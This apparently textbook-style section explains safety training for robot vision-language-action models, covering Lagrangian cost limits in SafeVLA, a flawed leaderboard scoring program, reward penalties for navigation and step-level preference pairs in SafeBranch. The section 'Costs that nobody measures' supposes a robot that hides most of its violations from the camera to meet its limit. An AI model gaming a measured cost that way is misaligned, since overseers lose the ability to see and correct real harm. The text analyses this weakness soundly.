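Suppose the noodle robot can learn one of three policies.

| Policy | Bowls served per evening | Violations per evening |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 0 |
| Careful | 8 | 1 |
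| Rushed | 10 | 6 |

The rushed policy scores highest when the penalty is below 0.4 bowls per violation, the careful policy when it is between 0.4 and 3, and the cautious policy when it is above 3. A designer who wants the careful policy has to guess a penalty in the middle range. If the designer instead sets a limit of one violation per evening, the careful policy is best, and nobody needs to decide how many bowls a violation is worth.

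Training programs usually enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty that adjusts itself:

minimise over the policy, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −J_r + λ(J_c − b)

The program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Han's limits on harmful help and refusals worked this way.

The limit applies to the average number of violations. If it were 1.5 per evening, the robot could be careful on 90% of evenings and rush on the other 10%, and it would serve more bowls than if it were always careful. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises this soft enforcement, and also notes that λ can oscillate during training and that results are sensitive to the training settings.

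In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a VLA in simulated homes, where a robot had to find objects, pick them up or fetch them from another room. An unsafe action adds 1 to the safety cost at each step where it occurs. A violation that develops over several steps, such as nudging a knife until it falls off a table, adds 1 at its last step. They compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task performance, and with FLaRe-RS, which, judging by its name, is a version with a shaped reward. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average safety cost.

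| Method | Find an object | Pick it up | Fetch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was slightly higher on each task. This is good evidence that safety training doesn't have to reduce task success, although a cost of 8.1 per fetching episode is still high. The results don't show that a limit is better than every possible penalty. In theory, the best policy under the limit also maximises the penalised reward if the designers fix λ at the right value. The limit's main advantage is that training searches for this value.

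### Costs that nobody measures

The limit applies only to the cost that the program measures. If the rushed robot hides five of its six violations from the camera, its measured cost is 1. It then meets the limit of one violation and serves more bowls than the careful robot. λ does not rise, because the measured cost is no higher than the limit.

Zhang and colleagues describe five sources of danger: tight corners, obstacles that have gone out of view, fragile objects near the target, precariously placed objects, and equipment the robot must not touch, such as a hot stove. None of these covers a burner the robot itself lights and leaves on. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) also points out that SafeVLA's cost is defined only for its own simulated environment, so a new kitchen or task needs new cost rules.

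A cost can also penalise harmless behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, audited VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard that reports success rates and safety costs for VLAs. Its released scoring program charged for fallen objects only when the robot succeeded, and it often compared an object's position with the wrong starting position. When the robot never moved, the program still judged that teapots had fallen in 86.7% of trials. Jiang scored the same recordings of two VLAs on one set of tasks with the released program and with a later version:

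| VLA | Safety cost, released program | Safety cost, later version |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 3.9 | 15.3 |

Jiang treats neither ordering as a reliable safety ranking. The false cost averaged 6.85 per success on these tasks. A robot trained with this cost function and a limit of 3 could succeed in at most 44% of episodes, however safely it behaved. Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 have scores consistent with the faulty family of programs.

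Xu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to navigate, using an ordinary reward with penalties. The robot earns 1 point per metre of progress and 100 for arriving. It loses 10 for each collision while acting, 5 for each collision while deciding, 10 for each traffic violation and 100 for failing. The model learned first from recorded attempts by an expert program that could read pedestrians' speeds from the simulator, and later also from its own attempts. Each result below comes from 32 episodes.

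| Method | Reached the destination | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 25.0% | 17.8 |
| Imitating the expert | 87.5% | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, expert's attempts | 78.1% | 3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, expert's and own attempts | 87.5% | 2.0 |

Rewarding progress can therefore coincide with better safety if the reward also penalises the relevant harm. But arriving earns 200 points more than failing, enough to offset 20 collisions at 10 points each. The benchmark counts contact with trip hazards, oil or water as safety events, but the reward does not directly penalise it. The comparison reports neither these events nor the rate of safe completion, so the improvement in collisions may not extend to either. Xu and colleagues conclude that different reward designs lead to different trade-offs, but this comparison changes the training method and data,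 so it cannot isolate the effect of any single reward term.

### Comparing two actions at the same moment

Safety often depends on one decision in a long attempt, whereas a reward for the whole attempt affects every action in it. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, therefore train a VLM on pairs of actions from the same situation. In one household task, the robot must put a peach on a dirty plate, and the safe action is to wipe the plate first. They build each pair as follows:

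1. A rule in the simulator detects a safety violation in one of the robot's own attempts.
2. GPT-4o identifies the responsible step if necessary and writes a short correction.
3. The simulator returns to that step, and the robot's model uses the correction to propose a safe action.
4. The training program removes the correction and trains the model to prefer the safe action to the original one.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 32 IS-Bench tasks that they had not used to create training pairs, and on variants of the benchmark with different target objects.

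| Training | Task success, 32 tasks | Safe completion, 32 tasks | Task success, new targets | Safe completion, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 3.1% | 80.3% | 4.8% |
| Imitating safe behaviour | 59.4% | 21.9% | 75.5% | 43.4% |
| Comparing whole attempts | 65.6% | 0% | 74.8% | 7.5% |
| Comparing actions at the same step | 59.4% | 28.1% | 69.4% | 46.9% |

Comparing actions at the same step worked far better than comparing whole attempts, which supports the idea that the signal needs to be tied to the right decision. But imitation alone accounts for most of the improvement, and comparing actions beat it by only two of the 32 tasks. Those tasks were also used to choose which version of each trained model to report, so the results in the first two columns are probably a little optimistic. Safety improved, but task success fell by about 6 points on the original tasks and 11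 points with new targets.

The method can only correct violations that a rule detects, and it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. In a test with a different simulator, training raised the model's accuracy on property-damage hazards from 3.4% to 42.8%, but accuracy on food spoilage stayed at 7.9%. The method produced no training pairs for falling and tripping hazards, and accuracy on those reached only 7.8%.
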